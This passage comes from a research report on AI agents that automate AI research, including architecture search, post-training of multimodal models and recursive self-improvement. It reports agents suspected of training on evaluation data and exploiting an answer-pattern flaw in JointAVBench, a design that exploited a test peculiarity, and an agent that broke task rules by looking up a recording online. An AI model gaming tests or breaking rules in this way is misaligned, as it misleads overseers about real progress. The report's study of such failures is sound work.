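Every system described here depends on small-scale trials, because training each candidate at full size would cost too much. This works only if the designs that perform best in these trials also do so at full size.

In the ASI-ARCH results, most designs kept their advantage at a larger size, but their rankings changed. Xu and colleagues retrained roughly 150 designs with 340 million weights, and 105 still beat the human baselines. HyenaMAFR, the design with the best test score at 20 million weights, led one baseline (Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet) by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million weights had led the same baseline by just 0.43 points at 20 million. Noise explains some of this change, since the small trials used 500 questions from each benchmark, which gives an average over seven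 benchmarks a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. The ranking of human designs also changed with size. Gated DeltaNet beat the original DeltaNet at 340 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

A much smaller change in size can also reverse a result. The GPT-6 Astra workers found that SwiGLU, a well-known gated version of the small network in each layer, helped when the model's vectors had 512 numbers but worsened the score from 0.951 to 0.958 when they had 768. Karpathy's changes, however, still helped when the model's depth was doubled.

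The most encouraging evidence comes from Meta's *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange standard kinds of layers in models with millions of weights. The researchers then scaled the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. This part of the project, AIRA-Compose, produced 14 architectures, some using only transformer layers and others combining them with Mamba layers. When trained at 1 billion weights, all 14 beat Meta's human-designed Llama 3.2. The best transformer-only design improved accuracy on practical tasks by 2.4%, and the best mixed design by 3.8%. Some designs also improved faster than Llama 3.2 as the computing budget grew, which would make them more valuable in larger models if the trend continued.

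However, these gains may come more from searching at small scale and then scaling up than from the agents. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026), an earlier search framework, used the same method to find designs that beat Llama 3.2 by up to about 2%, at sizes up to 8 billion weights. Pepe and colleagues report that their designs also beat Composer's, so the agents did add something, but a large part of the improvement over Llama did not require them.

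In AIRA-Design, the other half of the Meta project, 20 agents wrote attention mechanisms from scratch for the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of tasks with very long inputs. Their best designs fell short of the human record by 2.3% at matching documents and 2.6% at classifying text. These scores may not reflect the quality of the architectures very well, because *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) found that training methods have a large effect on them and called for a redesign of the benchmark. Still, the agents did better at arranging known layers than at writing new ones, as one would expect if their strength is recombination.

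### Small margins and reused tests

A search that runs hundreds of trials against the same test will find some designs that score well by luck. Even if 700 changes all had no real effect, the best would still beat the average by about three times the random variation between runs. In autoresearch, every trial also uses the same sample of held-out text, so an agent can gradually fit its design to that sample. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) guards against luck by retraining the final design from two new random starting points, but this doesn't remove the risk that the design suits one sample of text.

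Xu and colleagues kept six benchmarks out of their search, so we can check ASI-ARCH's finalists for this problem. The table gives average accuracy at 1.3 billion weights.

| Design | Eight benchmarks used in the search | Six new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 |
| Average of the five finalists | 56.53 | 45.03 |

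FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet falls from 1.52 points on the benchmarks that guided the search to 0.25 on the new ones. Overfitting could explain the drop, but Mamba2, which the search did not tune, also loses its advantage on the new benchmarks. The new benchmarks may be worse at separating models of this size. Either way, most of the headline gain of 0.97 points comes from the benchmarks used in the search.

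Agents that make bolder changes may be more exposed to this problem. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to choose its own research directions and then tested on improving small networks. It changed the network's computation, not just its settings, in 73% of runs, compared with 60% for the untrained version. It got the better final score in 55 of 100 paired runs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 18% of the time. In one run, it devised a substantially new architecture that scored well during the search but failed the final evaluation, because the design exploited a peculiarity of the test used during the search. The untrained agent kept the intended design and passed.

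## AI agents that improve multimodal models

Four projects from 2026 had research agents work with images, audio or video, so they test the design premise more directly than the experiments with text models. Liu, Wang and colleagues had agents train an existing model further, which changes its weights (*MMPostTrainBench*, 2026). Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, let an agent change only the training data. Safdar and Saadeldin asked an agent to redesign an image classifier's architecture (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, 2026). Liu, Ling and colleagues had an agent rebuild an AI assistant's memory, which is ordinary software outside the model (*OMNI-SIMPLEMEM*, 2026).

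| What the agents changed | Target | Kinds of data | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3-Omni, 30 billion weights | Images, audio, video, text | 144 runs of up to 24 hours |
| Training data | Vision-language model, 2 billion weights | Images and text | 19 trained models |
| Architecture and training settings | Vision transformer, up to 27 million weights | Images | About 100 experiments |
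| Surrounding software | Memory for assistants with frozen models | Text and images in the tests | About 50 experiments |

Only the image classifier got a new architecture, and it handles a single modality.

### Training an existing model further

In MMPostTrainBench, AI agents try to improve Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba that takes in text, images, audio and video. It is a mixture of experts that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights for each token. An agent gets this model, one task to improve it on, eight GPUs and up to 24 hours. It finds or writes training data, chooses a training method, tests candidate models on development questions and submits one. A separate program then scores the submission on questions hidden from the agent.

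Of the eight tasks, MMMU-Pro has questions about images, MMAU and MMAR about audio, and Video-MMMU and VideoMME-v2 about video. JointAVBench and OmniVideoBench require picture and sound together, and in SWE-bench Multimodal the model has to fix software bugs using images. Six agents attempted every task three times. Each run could use up to 192 GPU-hours, about as many as Arana and colleagues used for their whole Basque vision model.

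The unchanged model averaged 43.70% across the eight tasks. The table shows percentage-point changes from the unchanged model, except in the last column, which compares each agent's submission on MMMU-Pro with the best candidate that agent had trained in the same run.

| Agent | Tasks it trained for | Other tasks | Submission below best candidate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.73 | +0.75 | 5.38 |
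| GPT-5.6-sol | +0.67 | +0.23 | 1.45 |
| Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash | +0.09 | −1.20 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | −0.27 | +0.14 | 2.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.76 | −1.64 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.12 | −2.83 | 3.25 |

Submitting the original Qwen3-Omni model unchanged would have beaten three of the six agents. When scores were averaged for each agent on each task, 25 of the 48 averages (52.1%) were below the original model's score. A third of the changes were less than half a point in either direction. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-Omni to follow instructions and answer questions, so the easy improvements had probably already been made.

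Agents did better with audio, where 7 of 12 averages rose, than with video, where 3 of 12 did. The worst result was a drop of 10.99 points on Video-MMMU for Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about 22 of the 202 test questions. On software repair, the original model fixed 11 of 480 bugs, and the best agent raised that to an average of 15.

More time did not reliably help. GPT-5.6-terra used 23.7 of its 24 hours on average and still made the model slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after an average of 9.1 hours and did worst.

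### Side effects, poor choices and suspected cheating

Training a model for one task can make it worse at others, so Liu, Wang and colleagues took one submission from each agent for each task and tested it on two other kinds of task. Scores fell in 53 of the 96 checks. For example, after Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash trained the target model to answer image questions, the target's score on the audio benchmark MMAR fell by 9.88 points. The models that the six agents trained for software repair all became slightly better at image questions and slightly worse at audio.

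Claude Opus 5 seems to be the exception, with an average gain of 0.75 points on tasks it had not trained for, but nearly all of that gain came from JointAVBench. The average change on its other 13 checks was 0.04 points. JointAVBench is a poor test because the correct answer to 91.58% of its questions is D. The original model scored 59.94%, so it could improve its score by answering D more often, without processing any video or sound.

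Several agents' models made that shift. An audit covered one run per agent and task, and it flagged 10 of the 48 runs for suspected violations, such as training on evaluation data or exploiting patterns in the answers. Four of the ten were on JointAVBench, where the models from Gemini's and Qwen's flagged runs answered D 66% and 73% of the time, respectively. The benchmark's averages replace a flagged run's score with the original model's score. Even so, Gemini's average on this task was 4.97 points above the original model's score and Qwen's was 3.96 above, the two largest gains in the benchmark. Gemini's two other runs, which the audit did not cover, must have averaged about 67.4%, close to the flagged run's 71.3%. The same shortcut may well have produced much of Gemini's gain.

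Gemini's flagged model also lost 29.86 points on MMMU-Pro. Its tendency to answer D can't fully explain the drop, because Qwen's model answered D even more often and lost only 2.39 points.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents (2026)* points out that ordinary coding benchmarks give an agent a well-specified task, so they reveal little about what it does when it can exploit a flawed score. An unattended research loop gives the agent that opportunity over hundreds of consecutive decisions.

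Agents also failed to submit their best candidates. In one run on MMMU-Pro, Claude Opus 5 trained a candidate that scored 48.63%, almost 7 points above the original model, but submitted one that scored 43.26%. Part of such a gap is luck, as in the searches over text models. Agents had to choose using development scores, which were much noisier than the final test scores. In a run by Qwen 3.8 Omni Flash, the first two candidates both answered 62 of 137 development questions correctly, but scored 45.65% and 44.71% on the final test. With 137 questions, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the agent could not tell which candidate was better.

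### Keeping the old model unless the new one is better

Liu, Wang and colleagues built MMResearch, a framework that runs on top of an existing coding agent. In each round, the agent selects a direction, inspects images or recordings to diagnose an error, debates the proposed fix, carries it out, evaluates and records the result, and decides what to do next. Its notes link each explanation to a particular part of an image or clip, and a memory keeps successful recipes and failures for later rounds. The framework starts with the original model as its submission and replaces the current choice only when a new candidate also beats it on development questions that the agent did not use for screening.

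| Task | Original model | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with MMResearch | GPT-5.6-sol alone | GPT-5.6-sol with MMResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 41.91 | 41.72 | 43.74 | 41.88 | 44.21 |
| MMAR | 72.40 | 66.77 | 72.40 | 72.31 | 72.90 |
| VideoMME-v2 | 24.81 | 22.89 | 24.81 | 24.35 | 24.81 |
| OmniVideoBench | 39.61 | 31.86 | 39.61 | 42.99 | 42.61 |

The largest improvement from MMResearch, 7.75 points for Opus 4.8 on OmniVideoBench, only brings the score back to that of the original model. Four of the eight results with MMResearch equal the original score exactly, presumably because the framework found no better candidate and submitted the original. Submitting the original is a useful safeguard for a system that modifies its own successor, since a failed round then wastes money without weakening the model, but it does not show that the agent can improve the model.

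The gains over the original on MMMU-Pro are real but small. When the team removed the memory, Opus 4.8's gain fell from 1.83 points to 0.19. When it removed the notes that link explanations to images, the gain fell to 0.92. The second drop is about 11 of the test's 1,172 questions, so the value of the notes is uncertain.

### Changing only the data

Hugging Face's agent, Claude Opus 5, had a narrower task and got a clearer result. The model it worked on combines a ready-made image encoder, a language model with 1.7 billion weights and a small connector, all trained together. The agent could filter the training examples, change their proportions and order, repeat them, import other datasets and have another model write new questions. The agent could not edit the model, the training code or the scoring code, and the software halted the experiment if those files changed.

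A scheduler started a new session whenever a job ended, and the agent used a logbook to learn what earlier sessions had done. Over 64 sessions, it trained 19 models, and 7 other training runs failed. The agent's best mixture raised the average over ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8% and improved all ten scores. The baseline was the best mixture that Hugging Face's researchers had found after more than 200,000 GPU-hours of work. The agent had a budget of 11,000 GPU-hours, but it started with the data collection those researchers had built.

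The recipe that scored highest on the agent's own measure repeated scarce data, kept only the two thirds of each image source whose text best matched the pictures, and put long answers early in training and short ones late. The agent found that the number of distinct examples mattered less than expected. A run that went through 3 million examples 3.66 times scored 3.6% above the baseline on this measure, while a run with more than 8.3 million distinct examples scored 4.9% above it.

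Some of the gain may be specific to these benchmarks. The agent could read the benchmark questions, and it chose its mixtures using the same ten scores used to judge its success. In one case, it read all 2,114 questions in a perception test and found that 83.5% were about recognising people, places, artworks or text. It then cut the share of ordinary object recognition in the next mixture from 7.9% to 0.85%. A human researcher might do the same, but such a change is more likely to raise the benchmark score than to improve the model's visual perception.

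Stronger agents might achieve more. Hugging Face cites a test by the company Prime Intellect, in which 18 AI models tried to train a small text model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record, while Opus 5 closed just over half.

### Redesigning an image model

An ordinary vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to compare them. Safdar and Saadeldin chose a less familiar design so that their agent could not just copy a standard recipe. Their rules required attention between the network's channels, each of which records how strongly one feature appears at every position in the image, and forbade attention between positions.

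The agent worked for about ten weeks and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. It tested one change at a time and kept each one only if accuracy improved. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, but the first change accounted for 79.5% of that gain. That change added the small network that every ordinary transformer layer has after attention, and the agent only had to change a setting to add it. Over the whole series of changes, the model also grew from 1.7 million weights to 5.8 million.

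Progress then slowed. Of 29 later experiments, which mostly adjusted settings, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Safdar and Saadeldin responded by giving the agent access to research papers and encouraging it to change the code. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. Because Safdar and Saadeldin made several changes at once, it is unclear which one restored progress.

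ImageNet was harder, and only 2 of 18 ideas helped. Together they raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The more useful one adapted a published method called Linformer. The improved model had 20% more weights than the old one. In its notes, the agent repeatedly suggested switching to a fundamentally different kind of operation, but its next experiment was usually another variation on the same design.

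Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the rule of keeping a change only if it helps at once, which favours small, safe steps. But the agent also became cautious after bold ideas failed, even when the rules allowed another attempt. These observations come from a single run, so they might differ with another agent or problem.

Some results also reversed between small and larger models, as they did for text. Blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy by 0.68 points for a model with 5.8 million weights on CIFAR-10, but raised it by 0.77 points for a model with 22 million weights on a harder dataset. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger model and retested them only after the researchers told it to.

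This agent changed an architecture, so it supports the design premise more directly than the other three projects do. Its best ideas were standard components and adaptations of published methods, much like those of the text-model agents.

### Adding modalities outside the model

OMNI-SIMPLEMEM began as SimpleMem, a program that stores and retrieves text from an assistant's past conversations. Liu, Ling and colleagues used an automated research pipeline to extend it to images, audio and video. The pipeline wrote, tested and revised code through about 50 experiments in 72 hours, without human help during the experiments.

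In the resulting design, filters discard repetitive video frames, silence and duplicate text. The system then writes a short text summary of each remaining item and stores it with a link to the original file. When a user asks a question, the system searches the summaries by meaning and keyword, and opens longer descriptions or original files only if they seem relevant. The language model that answers the question is unchanged, as with the text model with a speech recogniser.

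The scores rose a great deal. The measure was F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of P, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and R, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long text conversations, F1 rose from 0.117 to 0.598. On Mem-Gallery, which adds images, it rose from 0.254 to 0.797.

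The largest single gain on LoCoMo came from fixing a bug. A missing parameter had made answers about nine times too long, which lowered F1 even when they were right. For example, if a nine-word answer contains the one-word reference, precision is 1/9, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.2. Fixing the bug raised the score from 0.117 to 0.322, and adding keyword search raised it to 0.464.

The comparison with the starting point overstates what the pipeline achieved. The original SimpleMem scored 0.432 on LoCoMo with the same language model, so the improvement over a working system was 0.166. On Mem-Gallery, one of the pipeline's first steps was switching to a stronger language model. Liu, Ling and colleagues tested the system only on text and images, so its handling of audio and video is unproven.

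The project is still good evidence that an agent can write a working multimodal system of 13,300 lines of code. It also illustrates a way to add modalities that requires fewer resources and leaves the base model's abilities intact. But it does not support the claim about architectures, because it did not change any network.

### Why multimodal research is harder for agents

A wrong answer about a chart is harder for an agent to diagnose than a wrong answer about text, which the agent can read in full. The model may have misread an axis, or read it correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake. These errors need different remedies. Practice with longer written reasoning may help with the arithmetic, but Liu, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that prompting a model to reason step by step can lower its scores on questions that mainly test perception. The agent also has to examine the data. Claude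 models take in images but not sound, so a Claude agent needs other tools to inspect a recording.

Video with sound must also stay synchronized. If an agent accidentally shifts the sound by two seconds while cutting training clips, a label such as "a man turns when a door slams" becomes wrong, even though the picture, sound and label are each fine by themselves. Training will still run normally, so the agent may not notice the mistake until it sees disappointing scores, and it may never notice.

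Trials also use a lot of compute. One of Hugging Face's training runs took 38 hours on eight GPUs, or 304 GPU-hours, about 3,600 times as much as one of the five-minute runs that text-model agents use in autoresearch. The whole project completed only 19 trials, so each misleading result matters more.

Automatic scores for multimodal models mislead agents in several ways. Hugging Face's agent spent days trying to fix a weakness on science questions that was partly due to an error in the grading program. The program accepted the letter B followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected it if a blank line came between them. With this grader, one of the agent's models scored 64.6% and the baseline 69.2%. After the agent found the error and Hugging Face corrected it, the scores were 77.6% and 76.0%, so the agent's model was better. In two other tests, the answer "4" earned full marks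 and "4." earned half.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the image. In *VISIONSI*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that improve their own instructions while the vision-language model inside them stays frozen. GEPA, an existing method, raised accuracy by 7.3 points across three models. When the team heavily blurred the images, 3.8 points of that gain remained, so about half of it did not depend on visual detail. In one case, GEPA had added "metal" to the instructions as an example of an answer about materials. The agent then correctly said that a bus was metal, but marked a bicycle as its evidence.

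They reduced the problem by giving credit for evidence as well as for answers:

credit = tanh(r / τ) · m · overlap

Here r is how much the model's confidence in the correct answer falls when the whole image is blurred, τ is a typical value of r, and m is the share of that fall caused by blurring only the region the model identifies as relevant. Overlap measures how well the region marked by the agent matches that one. If blurring the image makes no difference, as with a memorised answer, r and the added credit are both zero. Adding this credit to GEPA, together with a method for grouping similar questions, raised accuracy by 8.3 points on average. Jin and colleagues used no human labels for the regions, so an agent could use a similar check when it trains a model. The check would require running the model several times per example, though, adding computation to trials that already need a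 lot of it.

### No public example of the full claim

No research paper up to early December 2026 appears to describe an agent that designed a new architecture for joining modalities in a large model or added a modality to its own base model. Companies may have done either privately. The closest published idea is the image-and-text search space defined by Yu, Xie and colleagues, who reported no results for it.

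*The Trinity* (2026) describes "recursive self-improvement for multimodal agents", but the part that evolves is the harness, the software around the model. Jin and colleagues use the term in the same way. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists the model among the things a self-improving system can change, but defines this as a change to the model's weights. Like the pair (θ, Σ) that Ren and colleagues use, the survey's scheme has no separate place for architecture.

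In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction (2026)*, Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the code of programs that turn X-ray measurements into medical images, including programs with trainable networks. This is technically closer to designing multimodal architectures, but it produces a specialised tool and does not extend a foundation model.

Cost alone does not explain the gap, because a hundred runs of the size Hugging Face used would take 30,400 GPU-hours, or about $61,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The same set-up could test whether an agent can design a better connector, if the data were fixed and the agent could edit the model. Researchers outside the large companies would find it harder to have an agent extend its own base model. They do not have the weights of Claude, GPT or Gemini, so they would have to use an open model as both the agent and the target.

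## Whether a new modality helps the system design its successor

Even if an agent adds a modality to its own base model and keeps the old skills, the feedback premise holds only if the extended model is better at AI research than the original. No published experiment appears to compare the two directly, so the evidence comes from narrower tests of three ways a modality might help. The system might perceive something useful in the research, such as a plot or a program's interface. Training on the new data might teach it general skills that it also uses in text. Or the architecture built for the new data might process text better or with less compute.

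### Looking at plots

A program can run without an error message and still compute the wrong thing, and people often notice this only when they look at a graph. *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities* (Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia, 2025) adds a visual check to an AI research system. Whenever the system draws a plot, a language model lists the features a correct plot should have. A vision-language model then compares the plot with the list, without access to the code. If it reports a problem, another agent looks for the cause in the code.

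In one example, the system had to plot how the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, varies at different angular scales. Physicists label these scales with a number ℓ, which is larger for finer detail. The highest peak should be near ℓ = 220, but the first plot put it near ℓ = 900 and made it far too high. A library function had already multiplied the data by ℓ(ℓ + 1) / 2π, and the agent's code repeated the multiplication. This factor is about 7,700 at ℓ = 220 and grows with ℓ, so repeating it also shifted the peak. The vision model detected the misplaced peak, and the debugging agent traced the error to a single line of code.

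Gandhi and colleagues then wrote ten tasks. In each, the system received a data file and a hypothesis that did not fit the data, such as a simple oscillator when the real one was damped. The system had to find the right model.

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of ten |
|---|---|
| Coding agent with no feedback (three models) | 2, 2 and 3 |
| Planning added, with one agent reading printed statistics (two models) | 4 and 5 |
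| Full workflow, with a judge that reads statistics (two judges) | 5 and 5 |
| Full workflow, with the same two judges looking at plots | 7 and 8 |

Letting the judges look at plots changed five results, all from failure to success. If plots made no difference and the results were independent, all five changes would be improvements about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The results are not quite independent, because both judges gained on the same oscillator task. Each system also had only one attempt per task. It is still plausible that plots helped, because a judge that read only statistics often missed systematic patterns in the errors of a fit whose average values looked right. A program can test for a particular pattern only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

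The tasks came from physics and epidemiology, and the team generated each data file to contain a feature to find. Most of the research agents described earlier decide what to keep by comparing a single score, so seeing a plot might help them less.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does machine-learning research by proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. A vision model examines the plots from each experiment, and the software marks the experiment as faulty if a plot is misleading or lacks clear labels. The vision model later checks each figure in the system's paper against its caption and the text that refers to it.

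The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Even that paper had a caption with a wrong interpretation of a loss curve, and another figure contradicted the paper's claim about which model was better. The team also examined the code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. Checking figures would probably not catch this, because a plot of contaminated scores can look normal. An earlier version of the system had no vision model, but it also searched for experiments differently, so comparing the two versions could not isolate the benefit of vision.

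### Training data beyond text

Images and video might also help because developers are running short of text. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. After allowing for quality and repeated use, the study puts the supply in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens. This 50-fold uncertainty is much larger than the possible threefold gain from other modalities. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the study as predicting a "data wall" for text in about five years, and noted that AI-generated data could also add to the supply.

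Tripling the number of tokens does not triple what a model learns about programming. Suppose developers have T tokens of text and M tokens of other data, and each of the other tokens is worth s tokens of text for some skill:

effective text = T + s · M

If M = 2T, the total number of tokens triples. With s = 1, the effective amount of text also triples, but with s = 0.1 it rises by only 20%, and with s = 0 it doesn't rise. The effective amount can also fall, as it did in the joint training runs where captioned images interfered with text.

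Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, ran a test that is close to measuring s for images. They trained pairs of models from random weights at six sizes, up to 3 billion weights in use per token. Both models in a pair received the same text, in the same order, including captions and documents with pictures. One received the pictures, while the other received meaningless padding of the same length. The two therefore had the same amount of training and differed only in visual content, which is the control that a test of feedback needs. The team measured

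gap = (loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

On ordinary text, the gap averaged −0.006% and never exceeded 0.13% in either direction. Average scores on 15 text benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, were also nearly the same. On text that accompanied images, the gap grew from 3.35% to 8.09% as compute (C) increased, roughly in proportion to C^0.256, so ten times as much compute made the gap about 1.8 times as large. With more compute, the images became more useful for predicting the text that accompanied them, but they had almost no effect on other text.

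The one exception was in the largest pair, where the model trained with pictures did better on some spatial problems written entirely in words, especially finding locations, navigating and planning sequences of moves. Gains in geometry and physical common sense were less consistent. Keeping track of an arrangement while changing it might help someone design a network, but the experiment did not test that.

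Practice on visual tasks after the main training may help more. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training the model on image tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model's scores then rose on two sets of difficult text questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Such practice also exercises reasoning, so the gains may not have come from the images.

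Video can also teach skills that people rarely write down, such as where to click in an unfamiliar program. In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a model trained on unlabelled videos before supervised training completed 14.13% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 9.3% for a model given only the supervised training. The first model had more training, which may explain part of the difference. Such skills would help a research agent that has to use graphical software, but the agents described in earlier sections mostly write code and run commands.

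Transfer from text to other modalities seems to be stronger. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B only on text records of agents at work. The model's score on OmniGAIA, a benchmark in which an agent has to combine evidence from images, sound and video, rose from 3.6 to 13.1. Training on all the modalities raised it to 13.3. Both scores are low, but text alone produced nearly all of the improvement. A system that gets better at text-based research may therefore also get better at multimodal tasks, but the feedback premise requires transfer in the opposite direction.

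### Designs that might also improve text

If an architecture built for several modalities were also better for text, the extended model would gain research skills directly. The closest test is in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), for which Alibaba trained a text-only model, a vision-language model and an "omni" model that also took in sound, all of the same size.

The omni model scored higher than the text-only model on seven of 13 text benchmarks, lower on five and the same on one. Its average was 71.1, compared with 70.4. On the four programming benchmarks, which matter most for research, it scored 4.3 and 2.1 points higher on two, 1.0 lower on another and the same on the last. The report concludes that adding images or sound brought no measurable gains in language ability, while text substantially improved performance on images and sound. It describes the computing power as exactly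 matched, but also says the omni model trained on the same text plus additional data. The match may therefore apply only within each modality, which would make the small lead even weaker evidence of a better design.

Tong and colleagues found designs that lowered text perplexity in multimodal models, and a mixture of experts lowered it by far the most. But they compared multimodal designs with one another, and text models already used mixtures of experts. No published multimodal design appears to have clearly beaten a good text-only model on text with equal computing power.

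If a new modality helps the system design its successor, the help may be most likely to come from better handling of long sequences. Video calls for attention that uses less compute, which could also let a research agent read longer logs and larger programs. But Jet-Nemotron reports an attention design of this kind from work on text alone, so an agent could look for one without adding video.

### Using tools instead of a new architecture

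A system that can write code may not need a new architecture to work with sound and video. It can transcribe a recording, extract frames from a video and write a program to measure whatever else it needs. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents whose models took in only text and images with native multimodal models that took in the recordings directly. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment where they could install software and search the web.

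The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns are both for GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting, with and without direct access to images.

| Benchmark | Best native model | Best coding agent | GPT-5.4 with images | GPT-5.4 without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGAIA (research with several media) | 66.1 | 75.0 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| SocialOmni, level 1 (social perception) | 90.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 |
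| LVOmniBench (long videos with sound) | 69.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoZeroBench (difficult video questions) | 17.8 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 19.0 |

The agents scored higher on two benchmarks and the native models on the other two. Agents also used far fewer tokens on average, because they extracted only the parts of a recording they needed. On OmniGAIA, GPT-5.4 did slightly better without images, so that benchmark can't require much detailed vision. On the long videos, it scored 17 points lower without them.

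The comparison between tools and native perception is confounded because the underlying models also differ. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its OmniGAIA score from 55.0 to 75.0 without changing what it could perceive. That gain is still relevant to a self-improving system, because better reasoning helped more on this multimodal task than the native models' ability to hear did.

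One OmniGAIA question required the distance between a place named on a campus sign and another mentioned in an audio guide. The agent read the sign, but its first speech recogniser produced no intelligible text from the audio. The agent then tried to look up the recording online, which broke the rules. After that, it installed Whisper, a better speech recogniser, got the name of the second place and calculated the right answer, 169 kilometres.

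Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into six types: misperceiving audio, misperceiving video, giving up before examining enough of the material, wrong background facts, faulty reasoning and software problems. On OmniGAIA, wrong facts were the most common failure for three of the four agents they analysed, at 35% to 43%. For GPT-5.4 at its lowest setting, wrong facts caused 27% of failures, software problems 21% and giving up too early 20%. Native audio input would not directly fix any of these three problems. For another agent, however, 28% of failures came from misperceiving video.

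The agents could also improve without any change to their models, by changing only Σ in the notation used earlier. In one experiment, a separate agent read the logs of earlier attempts and used them to write reusable instructions. With these instructions, GPT-5.4's OmniGAIA score rose from 61.4 to 76.7, more than it did with instructions written by people.

Producing media was much harder. Chen and colleagues wrote 50 tasks, such as cutting a player's highlights from a 90-minute football broadcast, and the best agent passed only 24% of them. It is unclear how much native perception would help, since these tasks also require long plans and exact file formats.

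Agents need practice to use some tools well. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Tool-Space Extension Learning for Multimodal Agents*, gave an existing vision agent three specialist networks, which read text in images, detect objects and estimate depth. The agent attempted tasks with each network, and the team kept about 1,000 attempts per tool in which the answer matched an existing label. They trained a small adapter on these attempts, restricting its changes to avoid disturbing how the agent chose among its old tools. The agent's score on a benchmark that involves comparing objects across images rose from 38.4 to 50.6. Describing the new tools in the prompt without this training lowered the score to 27.1. Performance with the old tools fell by at most 0.3 points after training.

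The same approach could work for an unfamiliar sensor. An agent could train a separate network to interpret the sensor's data, then use that network as a tool without changing its own base model. If the network failed, the agent would lose that tool but keep its research ability.

### What tools miss

A plain transcript leaves out tone of voice, but a tool can put some of it back. *Speech-based Psychological Crisis Assessment using LLMs* (2026) describes a system for helpline calls that uses one model to transcribe the words and another to add notes about sobbing, sighing or a trembling voice. A language model then reads the annotated transcript. The notes help only if the second model picks out the right cues, and the language model can't go back to the audio.

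Native hearing does not guarantee an advantage here either. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that audio-language models represent information about how someone is speaking, but often do not use it in their answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes retaining acoustic information from using it, and argues for native audio in tasks that depend on emotion, sarcasm or a speaker's intent. Hearing did help AzeroS a lot with emotion recognition, so the problem may lie more in training than in the architecture.

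Fine motion is harder to recover. An agent that extracts one frame a second can miss a glance or a brief hand movement, and extracting every frame loses much of the token savings. Chen and colleagues suggest that native models do better on tasks that depend on precise timing or on matching sound to picture, which fits those models' lead on SocialOmni and LVOmniBench.

Tools are also slow. Qwen3-Omni can begin a spoken reply in 234 milliseconds, while GPT-5.4 at its highest setting made about 40 tool calls per question on the first level of SocialOmni. Chen and colleagues tested only stored files, so their results don't apply to live conversation or to controlling a robot. But most AI research, such as reading training logs, doesn't depend on reacting within a second.

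### A system that gives itself excellent hearing

A system that takes in text and images might design an architecture that gives it excellent hearing without losing any of its old skills. It might then begin another research cycle to make its successor better at programming.

| Step in the next cycle | Does hearing make it faster? |
|---|---|
| Find and read earlier work | Slightly, for recorded talks without transcripts |
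| Choose an idea | No |
| Write and debug the code | No |
| Prepare the training data | Only if the data include sound |
| Train the trial models | No, and audio parts may add to the cost |
| Read scores and plots | No |
| Examine the model's mistakes | Only if they involve sound |
| Decide what to keep | No |

If hearing speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor of k, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

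1 / (1 − f + f / k)

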